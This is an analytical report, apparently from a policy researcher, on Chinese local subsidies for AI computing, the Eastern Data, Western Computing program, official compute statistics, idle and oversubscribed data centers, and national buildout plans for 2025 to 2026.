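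City budgets are too broad to show voucher spending. Shenzhen pays for redeemed vouchers out of its science and technology research fund, which receives 9.1 billion yuan in 2026, according to the city's February 2026 budget report. The vouchers could take up to 5.5 percent of that fund, but the report doesn't list them separately. Shenzhen, Hunan and Jiangxi all publish notices before they pay, so someone could in principle add up the recipients round by round.

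Until then, the announced budgets are best read as upper limits. Jiangxi's second round suggests that claims may have been slow. The round was meant to cover spending between August and November 2026, but the province also accepted computing bills going back to January, partly to reach more users. It would have had little reason to do that if the program had run short of money.

The caps limit how many companies can benefit. Ten large users could use up Hunan's yearly budget, and 50 could use up Shenzhen's. Shanghai's 600 million yuan would support 2 billion yuan of rent at the standard 30 percent rate, but only 600 million if every recipient qualified for full coverage.

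### Whether vouchers help small companies

A young company that wants to train a model must spend heavily on computing before it has anything to sell. Renting spares it the cost of buying servers, and a voucher that halves the rent can double the number of experiments it can afford. The city doesn't have to predict which companies will succeed, because it subsidizes only computing that a company is also willing to pay for.

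The rules do not always favor the smallest users. In 2024, rules from 深圳市科技创新局 (2024) capped Shenzhen's vouchers at 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. A year later everyone could apply for up to 10 million, but the minimum bill of 500,000 yuan excluded companies that spent less. In July 2026 Shanghai added subsidies of up to 40 million yuan for companies that rent computing to build AI for industry, according to Yicai Global (2026). At a 30 percent rate, a company would need a bill of 133 million yuan to receive that much, far more than a small firm could afford.

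Beijing and Wuhan have moved the other way. Beijing's low caps keep a few big users from taking the whole budget, and Wang Shuo, the head of Wuhan's data bureau, said people running one-person companies in designated communities would be able to apply. Shanghai does both. In its designated "AI towns", eligible companies can receive up to 1 million yuan of fully subsidized computing, and the city is trying to pay such subsidies without requiring companies to apply.

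Small companies also benefit only if the voucher leads them to do something new. Jiangxi's voucher rules took effect on 6 August 2026 but are backdated, so a company can claim for computing it rented in February. That payment may help the company survive, but it cannot have caused the rental.

Users keep most of the subsidy when many servers stand idle, because providers compete for customers. When good chips are scarce, a provider can raise its rent by part of the voucher's value. For example, if a provider responds to a 50 percent voucher by raising its price from 1 million yuan to 1.2 million, the customer pays 600,000 yuan and saves 400,000, while the city spends 600,000.

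### False claims

Officials evidently expect some cheating. Shanghai asks applicants to list every training job with its start and end times to the second, and to bring the original log files to the review for spot checks. In the commission's sample form, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 88 percent of them. The city uses the form to help verify and calculate the subsidy, so a company that leaves rented chips idle may get less. Under rules from 江西省发展改革委 (2026), Jiangxi can reclaim money it paid on false documents and bar the company from further vouchers. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Hunan exclude suppliers linked to the customer by ownership.

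These checks are better at catching fake computing than inflated prices. Suppose a company and a provider agree on a true price of 1 million yuan but write 2 million in the contract. With a 50 percent voucher, the company transfers 1 million and the city pays the other million. If the provider secretly returns the company's money, the company gets the computing for free and the provider still receives its full price. Because the logs would show real jobs and the bank records a real payment, an auditor would have to know the going rate for such servers to notice the inflated price. The safeguards are evidence that officials see the risk, but they don't indicate how common fraud is.

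Applying for several subsidies for the same bill is another risk. Shanghai rejects projects that have other city money. Shenzhen's 2026 checklist, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), is more lenient and excludes a project only if other public subsidies for its computing exceed half of the contract, so a company could add a district's subsidy to the city's voucher.

### Support for local providers and Chinese chips

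Most vouchers tie the user to a local supplier. Providers on Shanghai's recommended list must be established in the city, unless they are national telecom operators, according to 上海市经济信息化委 (2025). Shenzhen requires providers to operate in the city, and Beijing requires them to have a base there for AI computing services. In Hunan, suppliers must connect to the provincial platform. The AI support measures of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, encourage companies to use computing from the district itself.

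Vouchers for local computing can waste money nationally even when they benefit the city. Suppose a training job costs 1 million yuan in a local data center and 700,000 in an inland province with cheap power. A 30 percent voucher lets the company pay 700,000 yuan in either place. If the company stays local, the city spends 300,000 yuan on the voucher, and the country uses 300,000 yuan more in resources than the job required. The city may still consider this a good deal, because the order brings work to a local data center that might otherwise be partly idle.

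Some local rules make practical sense because officials can inspect a nearby data center more easily, and applications that need quick responses work better on servers close to the user. But Shenzhen reserves its vouchers for training jobs, which can usually run far away.

Some cities also use vouchers to steer demand toward Chinese chips. Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, covers up to 30 percent of the price of domestic computing and 10 percent for other computing, under a three-year policy from 温州市人民政府办公室 (2025). At those rates, a user pays 700,000 yuan for a domestic service priced at 1 million yuan and 900,000 yuan for a foreign-chip service at the same price. The foreign-chip service would have to be priced 22 percent lower to match. Beijing also encourages providers to use domestic chips and software, but it doesn't pay a higher rate for doing so.

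Shanghai's standard voucher is less strict about which chips qualify. The sample audit in its 2026 notice lists rent for Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, so companies can evidently claim for foreign hardware. The city supports domestic chips separately, by paying up to 10 percent of the cost of building facilities that use them.

Local vouchers tie many users to data centers in their own city. To pool the country's chips, as in *AI 2027*, the government would have to break many of these arrangements.

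### Cheaper electricity and loans for data centers

Vouchers lower the customer's bill, while other local subsidies lower the operator's costs. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, subsidizes computing and electricity, and is seeking lower power prices and a trial of direct supply from renewable plants, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

Electricity discounts can be worth more than a voucher program. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so every 0.1 yuan off the price per kilowatt-hour saves it 87.6 million yuan. At an illustrative price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its yearly bill is 438 million yuan. If a province halved that price for data centers that run domestic chips, the operator would save 219 million yuan ($32 million) a year, more than the announced voucher budgets of Hunan and Wuhan combined. At 60 percent of full load, it would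 save about 131 million yuan.

Hardware like that in *AI 2027* needs about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a 100-megawatt site could hold 100,000 of them. At Dean's 2026 price of $20,000 each, they would cost 13.6 billion yuan, and the electricity discount would save 1.6 percent of that a year. A company could choose a site because of the discount, but the discount is less likely to determine whether it can afford to build at all.

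A chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work doubles the power bill, and half-price electricity only cancels that increase. Epoch AI's ownership and power estimates suggested that Chinese-owned chips need at least twice as much electricity for the same work as the world average. A discount limited to domestic chips might therefore only offset their higher running costs, leaving the operator no better off than with more efficient foreign hardware.

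Hangzhou subsidizes loans instead. For new computing projects of at least 50 million yuan, the city pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest, but no more than half of the total interest and no more than 10 million yuan per company a year. At the full 1.5 points, a company reaches the 10 million yuan limit with a loan of about 670 million yuan. Under a draft from Shanghai's Pudong district, operators would receive 2 to 4 percent of their server spending on clusters of at least 1,000 chips completed in 2024 and 2025. The district would spread each instalment over three years, so operators would receive some of the money long after paying for the servers.

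### City investment companies

Cities invest far more in shares than they offer in vouchers. Shanghai's state investment company reported more than 47 billion yuan of completed investments across several industries from January to September 2026. The city advertises 1 billion yuan a year for all its vouchers.

Only part of this money is for chips and AI. A subsidiary of the company manages three funds of funds, which invest through sub-funds in chips, biomedicine and AI. In January 2026 they picked 17 sub-funds and planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into them, including 1.4 billion for chips and about 1.57 billion for AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Selection took six months from the public call, and the sub-funds still had to finish raising money and buy shares in companies.

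The same article put the three funds' investments to date at about 41 billion yuan. This figure almost certainly counts investment decisions rather than payments. Three months later, GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the accumulated investment decisions of the three leading* (2026) reported cumulative decisions of more than 50 billion yuan, including 8.2 billion from the first quarter. Decisions before that quarter therefore came to roughly 42 billion yuan, close to the 41 billion reported as "invested" in January.

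In the first quarter, sub-funds made first-time investments of nearly 600 million yuan in 15 projects, about 7 percent of what the parent funds decided to commit in the same period. AI received 29 percent of the 600 million and chips 13 percent, about 250 million yuan together. Another 15 projects received more than 3.7 billion yuan in follow-up investment, 86 percent of it for chips, so chip companies that already had backing attracted most of the quarter's money. It is unclear whether all of the 3.7 billion came from these sub-funds or some came from other investors in the same rounds.

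Smaller places can spend their funds faster. According to 张 and 徐, Jiujiang set up a 2-billion-yuan fund and had put out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. If that figure describes cash, the city has disbursed more than half of its fund, a far larger share than Big Fund III's known deals represent. Money is easier to spend on infrastructure, since a single building project can absorb hundreds of millions of yuan. However, the Jiujiang article promotes the city, and its wording could also cover money the fund has only allocated.

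### Cities bidding against each other

Local governments consider what their neighbors offer when they set these subsidies. In a 2025 draft plan, Hangzhou aimed to have the lowest computing costs in the country (杭州市, 2025). The city also wanted local AI funds to total more than 100 billion yuan that year, well above the size of the national AI fund. Shenzhen more than tripled its voucher cap between 2024 and 2025. According to Securities Times, Hubei province plans to raise the share of the bill that its vouchers cover and extend them to AI models and tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge.

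If a higher voucher persuades a company to move, the new city gains taxes and jobs at the old one's expense, and the country has no more computing than before. Companies profit from this rivalry because a firm that can choose between several cities can ask each for more, much as DeepSeek could choose among its investors. The January 2025 ban on luring companies with investment funds does not cover vouchers.

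Rivalry also has some benefits. The eight programs have tried different rates, caps and ways of paying, and a city can copy whatever works elsewhere. Vouchers are also less wasteful than local data centers if demand fails to appear, because a city can end a mistaken voucher policy after a year or two, while an empty building lasts longer.

Officials have begun to respond to the cost. In its February 2026 budget report, Shenzhen's finance bureau promised to bring order to tax breaks and subsidies to prevent "involution-style" competition, the official term for rivalry that exhausts everyone. It also wants to limit public money in competitive industries and remove subsidies that do not work. In Shanghai, an August 2026 plan for private investment keeps the vouchers but calls for computing subsidies that comply with laws and regulations, 第一财经 reported. Shenzhen will soon have to choose between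 limiting its subsidies and protecting its reputation as an AI city. The measures that set its 500-million-yuan ceiling expire in mid-December 2026, and its voucher providers' current approvals expire at the end of that month.

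## Counts and site reports: what the data-center programs built and how much is used

China had 2,185 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity, the official measure of AI hardware, at the end of June 2026 (Zhou and Tang, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). One exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, so the total is nominally equal to about 2.2 million H100 chips. Many centers backed by local governments were largely idle in 2025, but a year later Chinese companies were paying sharply higher rents for the best chips. No public statistic shows what share of China's AI chips is in use.

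### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In February 2022, Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program to shift data centers from the crowded east coast to the interior. The east then had 80 percent of China's computing power, while the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy, according to Irene and Nick's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. Construction in Beijing cost ten times as much as in the western provinces, and electricity almost twice as much, Tom's Hardware reported. The plan was to send jobs that tolerate delay, such as storing files and training models, to the west and keep services that have to answer users quickly in the east.

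The program names eight regional hubs and ten clusters within them where operators should build. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists the capacity that each cluster or its province had reported by the end of 2024.

| Hub | Clusters | Reported capacity, in exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | – |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 |
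| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 |

Four of the program's hubs, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are remote, but the other four surround some of China's largest cities. Irene and Nick conclude that the program mostly pushes data centers to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Official figures support them only in part. In June 2026, the east had 55.9 percent of intelligent computing capacity and the west 32.6 percent, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). At about a third of the national total, the western build-out is substantial, although the official "west" includes the large cities of Chengdu and Chongqing.

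Cheap power, the main argument for moving data centers west, matters less for AI than for ordinary computing. The NDRC, China's planning agency, pointed out that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which are by far the largest expense in an AI data center. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity accounts for about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site.

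The cost of long-distance data lines can cancel the saving. Hanso reports that a private 1-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is 75 percent of the total cost of some computing jobs. Routes can also be indirect, as with data from Qingyang, which travel west to Lanzhou before heading to the coast.

### What the program cost

By the end of June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar) and had led to total investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024). The National Data Administration, which provided both figures, did not say how much came from the state. Hanso lists central budget funds and very long-term treasury bonds among the funding sources for the national data infrastructure. The largest investors include the three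 state telecom companies and two private companies, Huawei and ByteDance.

In April 2022, an NDRC official forecast more than 3 trillion yuan of investment in the clusters by the end of 2025, Yicai Global reported. The 200 billion yuan reached by mid-2024, with 18 months left, is about 7 percent of that. The official also said that 25 projects begun in early 2022 had spurred more than 190 billion yuan of investment. That figure was probably the planned value of the projects, while the 200 billion is probably closer to money spent. If both covered the same spending, almost nothing would have been added in two years.

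Reuters (2025) tried to measure state purchases directly from government procurement documents for computing centers. It found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, up from just over 2.4 billion in 2023. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang.

The 2024 sum is about 4 percent of 560 billion yuan, the amount that would match peak spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of GDP. The sum could be too low, because state telecom companies and city investment firms often buy through their own tenders. It could also overstate the amount paid out, because procurement documents record intended or awarded purchases, which buyers may cancel or pay for late. Reuters did not say how many documents it reviewed.

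### The official count of computing power

| Date | Intelligent computing capacity, in exaflops | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Not stated, probably 32-bit |
| June 2025 | 788 | Not stated, evidently 16-bit |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16-bit |

The 2024 figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the June 2025 figure from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the end-of-2025 figure from the National Data Administration's annual report. The other three come from MIIT.

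China's capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, rising by about 800 exaflops in the second half of 2025 and about 600 in the first half of 2026. Two agencies produced these figures, so part of the slowdown may come from differences in what they count.

Much of the growth in 2025 came from newer chips. Between June and December, the number of standard server racks rose 27 percent, from 10.85 million to the 13.73 million reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), while intelligent computing capacity doubled. The average rack therefore held much more AI computing power, as one would expect if operators were installing dense AI servers rather than ordinary ones.

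### What an exaflop leaves out

A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact, and AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) quotes an engineer at the chip start-up Moore Threads as saying that going from 16 to 8 bits doubles computing efficiency. Going from 32 to 16 bits can increase speed far more, because AI chips have special circuits for 16-bit calculations. With those circuits, an H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second as in ordinary 32-bit mode.

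The rise in the official figure from 90 to 788 exaflops in six months is therefore mostly a change of unit. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's 2024 capacity at 725.3 exaflops, as Gu reported, eight times the official figure for that year.

Local figures have the same problem. Zhangjiakou reports its capacity in 32-bit operations and Ningxia in 16-bit, while most of the other hubs state no precision. The figures in the hub table add up to 278 exaflops, when China's total computing power was 280, almost certainly in 32-bit operations. That would leave 2 exaflops for Shanghai, Beijing and everywhere else. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that Jiangsu, a rich eastern province, had 65.51 exaflops of intelligent capacity at the end of 2025. That is only 4 percent of the national total, though Jiangsu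 ranks third in the provincial ranking Irene and Nick take from an MIIT think tank. Jiangsu probably used 32-bit operations as well.

The total also doesn't distinguish between old and new chips. A few thousand aging processors can have the same combined peak as a few hundred new ones, but they have less memory and slower connections, so they cannot train the same models. The peak is also theoretical. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and usually achieve well under half their peak.

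In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes three rates: how much equipment is in the racks, how much of it has been allocated to customers, and how much steadily does productive work. Suppose a center has installed 1,000 petaflops, and customers rent 70 percent of that capacity, use what they rent 60 percent of the time, and reach 40 percent of its peak speed when they do. The center then delivers 168 petaflops on average, but the national count includes the full 1,000.

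China publishes only the rack rate, the share of rack space that holds equipment, whether or not that equipment is switched on. In June 2026 it was 71.4 percent across all computing facilities, including those not used for AI. ITHome uses the Chinese term, 上架率, but Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translated it as "utilization rate", which could easily lead readers to conclude that China's chips are busy 71 percent of the time.

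### Independent counts

The official count rose from the equivalent of about 0.8 million H100s in June 2025 to 2.2 million in June 2026, an increase of 1.4 million. *AI 2027* assumed that China would add 1.5 million over the same year and reach 3 million. The scenario's forecast of new hardware was close to the official increase, although the scenario started from a higher stock and included chips rented abroad.

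Epoch AI's estimate that China owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 implies a smaller stock than the official count. If the world total was then around 17 million H100-equivalents, as the growth rates behind *AI 2027* imply, China's share was about 0.9 million. The official count for that date corresponds to 1.6 million. Epoch AI leaves out some chips, while the official total probably includes many old ones that no frontier developer would want. Officials may also have used the peak speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations in which half of the numbers are zero, which are double the ordinary peak speeds.

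Shipments by Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, are another check on the official total. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. At roughly 0.8 petaflops for a 910C and 0.35 for the older 910B, two years of shipments come to about 750 exaflops, almost half of the official total at the end of 2025. The rest would have to come from Nvidia chips and smaller Chinese suppliers, which is plausible if the total includes older hardware.

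*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, more than 40 percent of the 56 gigawatts expected in the United States by the end of 2026. That is a much higher proportion than China's share of AI chips suggests, but much of the space holds ordinary servers or nothing at all. State telecom companies own a third of the space, and ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth, nearly all of it rented.

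### Idle and canceled centers

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that many new Chinese AI data centers stood empty. Chen interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells AI servers, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The interviews are good evidence that some owners were desperate for customers, but they can't show how common this was. The most quoted figure, that up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused, came from Chinese news outlets, as TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* also notes. That figure is an upper limit and did not come from a survey.

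Chen also counted more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, at least 150 of them completed by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. The rest had not necessarily failed. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which Irene and Nick cite, counted nearly 150 centers in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 under construction or in planning.

The same newspaper described a data center in western China, more than 20 kilometers outside its city. Less than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent of capacity, so the center was using less than 15 percent of the capacity it was built for. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

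Reuters reported in July 2025 that more than 100 data-center projects had been canceled over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Four sources estimated utilization at around 20 to 30 percent, but Reuters did not say which centers they knew, and they may have meant either the share of servers allocated or the share of chips in use. Cancellations can be good news, because a city that stops a project before buying the servers saves most of the money.

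Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34 to 41 percent of rack space in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, all part of the official program. Many western centers were storing data instead of computing with it. The figure is more useful than a national estimate because it applies to specific program sites and a
 specific measure.

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), an MIIT think tank, wrote that use of AI computing centers varied widely. It said that those led by local governments or state investment platforms in particular needed to become more useful. MIIT promotes computing, so its think tank has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

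Investors and local governments built centers without checking demand because they expected the state to buy the computing power, a project manager told Reuters. Local rules often required government-built centers to use domestic chips and software, which ran only certain models, according to a former SenseTime manager in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024). Companies that wanted to train foreign models needed Nvidia chips and had to go elsewhere.

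The NDRC responded in 2025 with a national review. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One of Reuters' sources said new projects would need a signed buyer and a minimum rate of use. Zhongwei now gives builders incentives only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

### A shortage of the best chips in 2026

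By July 2026, the complaints had shifted to shortages of advanced computing capacity, which *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributed to demand from language models and AI agents. Part of the lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused. In September, *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) described restricted access to high-end chips as the largest cost burden for Chinese AI data centers.

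Prices support these reports. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all raised their cloud computing prices in 2026, some by more than 30 percent, according to Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper. Around Beijing, the monthly rent of an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). With the usual eight chips per server, that is an increase from about 11 to 16 yuan per chip-hour, or $1.60 to $2.40 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The rent figures deserve some caution because they come from securities firms that also recommend computing-rental companies, but the cloud companies' own price lists also show increases.

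Buyers are also signing much larger contracts. A subsidiary of the industrial group Hec Tech won a computing-services deal worth up to 12 billion yuan in June 2026 and another worth up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) by mid-July, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). Together, they could exceed all the state purchases Reuters found for 2024, though the customers will pay over the life of the contracts.

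The companies short of computing power are mainly AI developers and cloud providers that need recent chips in large clusters. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told Yicai Global in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells computing power and gains when customers expect scarcity, but it is also spending heavily. Everlyn and colleagues report that capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. All three companies spent more cash than they brought in. These private companies spent 136 billion yuan in that one quarter, more than five times the state purchases in Reuters' count for 2024.

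### Why some chips are scarce and others idle

Growing use of AI models best explains the higher rents. CFi.CN reports that Chinese models processed 175 trillion tokens a day in 2026, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier. A popular service needs chips every day, whereas a company can stop renting once it has trained a model. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so its rent would normally fall as newer chips arrive. Instead, it rose by almost half in five months, which means that customers wanted more computing power than the newer chips supplied.

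Better chips help explain why older centers stay empty. If a new chip does the same work with half the electricity, a customer may refuse an old one even at a steep discount. Software adds to the problem. Liang lists compatibility first among the reasons for idle capacity, ahead of weak coordination between buyers and sellers and poor scheduling.

Training a leading model takes a cluster of more than 10,000 high-end chips, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, while a center with a few hundred petaflops is enough to run a finished model or train a small one. Hundreds of smaller centers therefore cannot substitute for a large cluster, however many exaflops they have in total. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Gu and Yang, 2026) reports that China had 42 of the large clusters at the end of 2025 and 52 by June 2026.

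Some could still run finished models for customers, but their location is a disadvantage for this work. Many western sites lacked fast fiber connections, skilled staff and local customers, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Several small western centers might have suited the training jobs of 2023, which tolerated delay, but by 2026 demand had moved toward services that answer users immediately.

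The government has made some progress in pooling scattered sites, which could in principle put idle servers to work. A national computing marketplace has attracted more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a single database that shows each center's status in real time. ITHome reports that he described this as the first of three stages of a national network.

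Customers can use the marketplace to find free servers, but this does not help if the servers are too far away, as in Gansu, or use Huawei chips that cannot run software written for Nvidia. Liang still found poor scheduling in July 2026, and the government's target for connecting public computing power nationwide is 2028. Pooling has therefore contributed little to the change so far. It would matter more in a mobilization, because officials would need to know where chips are before requisitioning them. The database gives them much of that information, but no power over what the owners run.

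A mismatch between the chips China has and the chips customers want fits the evidence better than a simple turn from surplus to shortage. Everlyn and colleagues found both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity in September 2026, and Zheng said in November that surplus and shortage coexisted. The 2025 reports were mostly about centers backed by local governments, whereas the 2026 reports concern the market for advanced chips. Both markets probably had problems in both years. The clear change was in demand for advanced chips, and no published figure suggests that the western centers have filled up.

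### Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia, in northern China, has attracted more private money than most western hubs. Wind and solar power there cost data centers about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily. The climate allows natural cooling for almost ten months a year, and data reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan ($29 billion).

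The 200 billion yuan probably includes planned as well as completed work. At Dean's price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 1.5 million units, but the official count for all of western China in June 2026 corresponds to only 0.7 million. Part of the money also pays for land, buildings and power equipment.

Power prices alone don't explain the rush to Inner Mongolia. If electricity near Beijing costs twice as much, a 100-megawatt site saves about 307 million yuan a year by moving there. Such a site could power about 70,000 H100s, including cooling, and they would earn about 10 billion yuan a year at November's rents if all were rented. The saving equals about eleven days of that rent. An operator gains more from opening a few weeks earlier or keeping its chips busy than from a year of cheaper power, and being close to Beijing helps keep the chips busy. Gansu and Ningxia also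 have cheap power, but their clusters at Qingyang and Zhongwei had filled little more than a third of their racks.

Construction is also fast. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) suggests that a Chinese cloud company could in principle open a 100-megawatt training campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, within a year, but could not get enough AI chips to fill it. Subsidies for buildings or electricity do not ease that shortage.

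The state's contribution in Inner Mongolia is large, but its value is hard to estimate. Beijing chose the region as one of the eight hubs, and the Horinger cluster near the regional capital, Hohhot, depends heavily on state companies. Hanso lists seven investors there, and only Huawei is private. The others are the three state telecom companies and three state-owned banks, which need data centers for their own operations. Neither Hanso nor China Daily says how much these companies have invested.

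State money also reaches the region through the electricity grid. China's state-owned grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan nationwide from 2026 to 2030, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That is about 1 trillion yuan a year, far more than any computing program, and data centers in places like Inner Mongolia could not sell their services without the power lines. But factories and households use the same grid, so only a small part of that investment belongs in an estimate of state spending on AI. The region's low power price isn't necessarily a subsidy, because a region with more wind power than it can export would sell it cheaply anyway.

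## Official plans and press reports: the larger programs of 2025 and 2026

Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026. That is almost six times the registered capital of Big Fund III. In July an official cited an estimate twice the plan's size for all computing investment, most of it by companies. Neither figure is a budget. A separate 800-billion-yuan financing program began paying out in September, but it also covers projects such as battery plants and power stations.

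### The two-trillion-yuan plan

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the NDRC and other agencies were planning computing hubs across the country and wanted to connect them into one network by 2028. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, which would leave little room for Nvidia.

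The money would come mainly from central government debt and from state funds for strategic industries. The debt would include ultra-long-term special government bonds, which usually run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would make up the rest. The 2 trillion yuan excludes what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centers.

The plan averages 400 billion yuan a year, or about 0.3 percent of China's 2025 GDP. If special bonds supplied half, they would have to raise 200 billion yuan a year. 第一财经 reported that the NDRC had allocated about 1 trillion yuan from such bonds for 2026 by the end of June. Computing's share would equal a fifth of that, so it should be easy to spot among the projects the bonds pay for.

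The sources also said that integrating the power grid with the computing network, as Beijing wants, could bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. But Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, reported in May that the NDRC already expected more than 5 trillion yuan of grid investment between 2026 and 2030. The full grid program and the data centers together would cost over 7 trillion yuan, so Bloomberg's 5 trillion probably includes only part of the grid program. Most of that 5 trillion would then go to power equipment, much of which factories and households need anyway.

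Bloomberg said the plan was still in early discussions and its details could change. Several people confirmed the financing and the 80 percent share, but only one said the state telecom companies would run most of the centers. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance did not respond to questions.

Many other outlets carried the story but added little evidence. Reuters' *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) attributes the plan to Bloomberg, as does Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, which also warns that Chinese chip production may be too small to meet the 2028 date. Better evidence came in July, when Xinhua, the state news agency, approvingly quoted an expert from Bloomberg's coverage on the benefits of the computing network. Xinhua is unlikely to have done so if the government wanted to discredit the story,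 though the quotation does not confirm the sum or the financing.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given this figure, about 2 trillion yuan, in January 2025, when three agencies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. The officials expected the guidelines to lead to that much total investment over five years.

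That earlier 2 trillion was a forecast of investment from all sources, while Bloomberg's 2 trillion excludes the private technology companies and would come mainly from the state. Bloomberg's sources may have been repeating the old forecast, in which case the state's share could be much smaller than the article suggests. Or they may have been describing a new plan, with the state paying for most of an investment it had previously expected to share. The totals and five-year periods match, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but people who had seen a draft of the plan should know how it would be financed.

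### Computing as one of six national networks

On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, made the computing network a national priority, along with five other networks: water, the power grid, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. On 9 May the State Council called for work to start on large projects that were ready, 第一财经 reported. Officials present the six networks chiefly as a way to raise investment and domestic demand. China's growth slowed to 4.3 percent in the second quarter, the weakest in more than three years.

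The NDRC estimated that investment in the six networks and related fields would exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. Only a small part of this concerns AI. The related fields include transport and facilities for low-flying aircraft such as drones. In May, the NDRC promised to issue plans for the networks, break their targets down by year, and fund them with government money, policy-finance tools and private investment.

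The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the main official text behind the computing network. Its outline has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The passages quoted by Xinhua and 第一财经 call for a nationwide integrated network and several levels of computing facilities, and continue the Eastern Data, Western Computing project. They also call for "orderly" construction, a word that reflects the experience with idle centers. They do not give a funding amount.

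China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) reports that MIIT's five-year plan, published on 7 September, sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity by 2030 and 3.8 trillion yuan of cumulative investment in information infrastructure. The investment figure also includes mobile networks and broadband.

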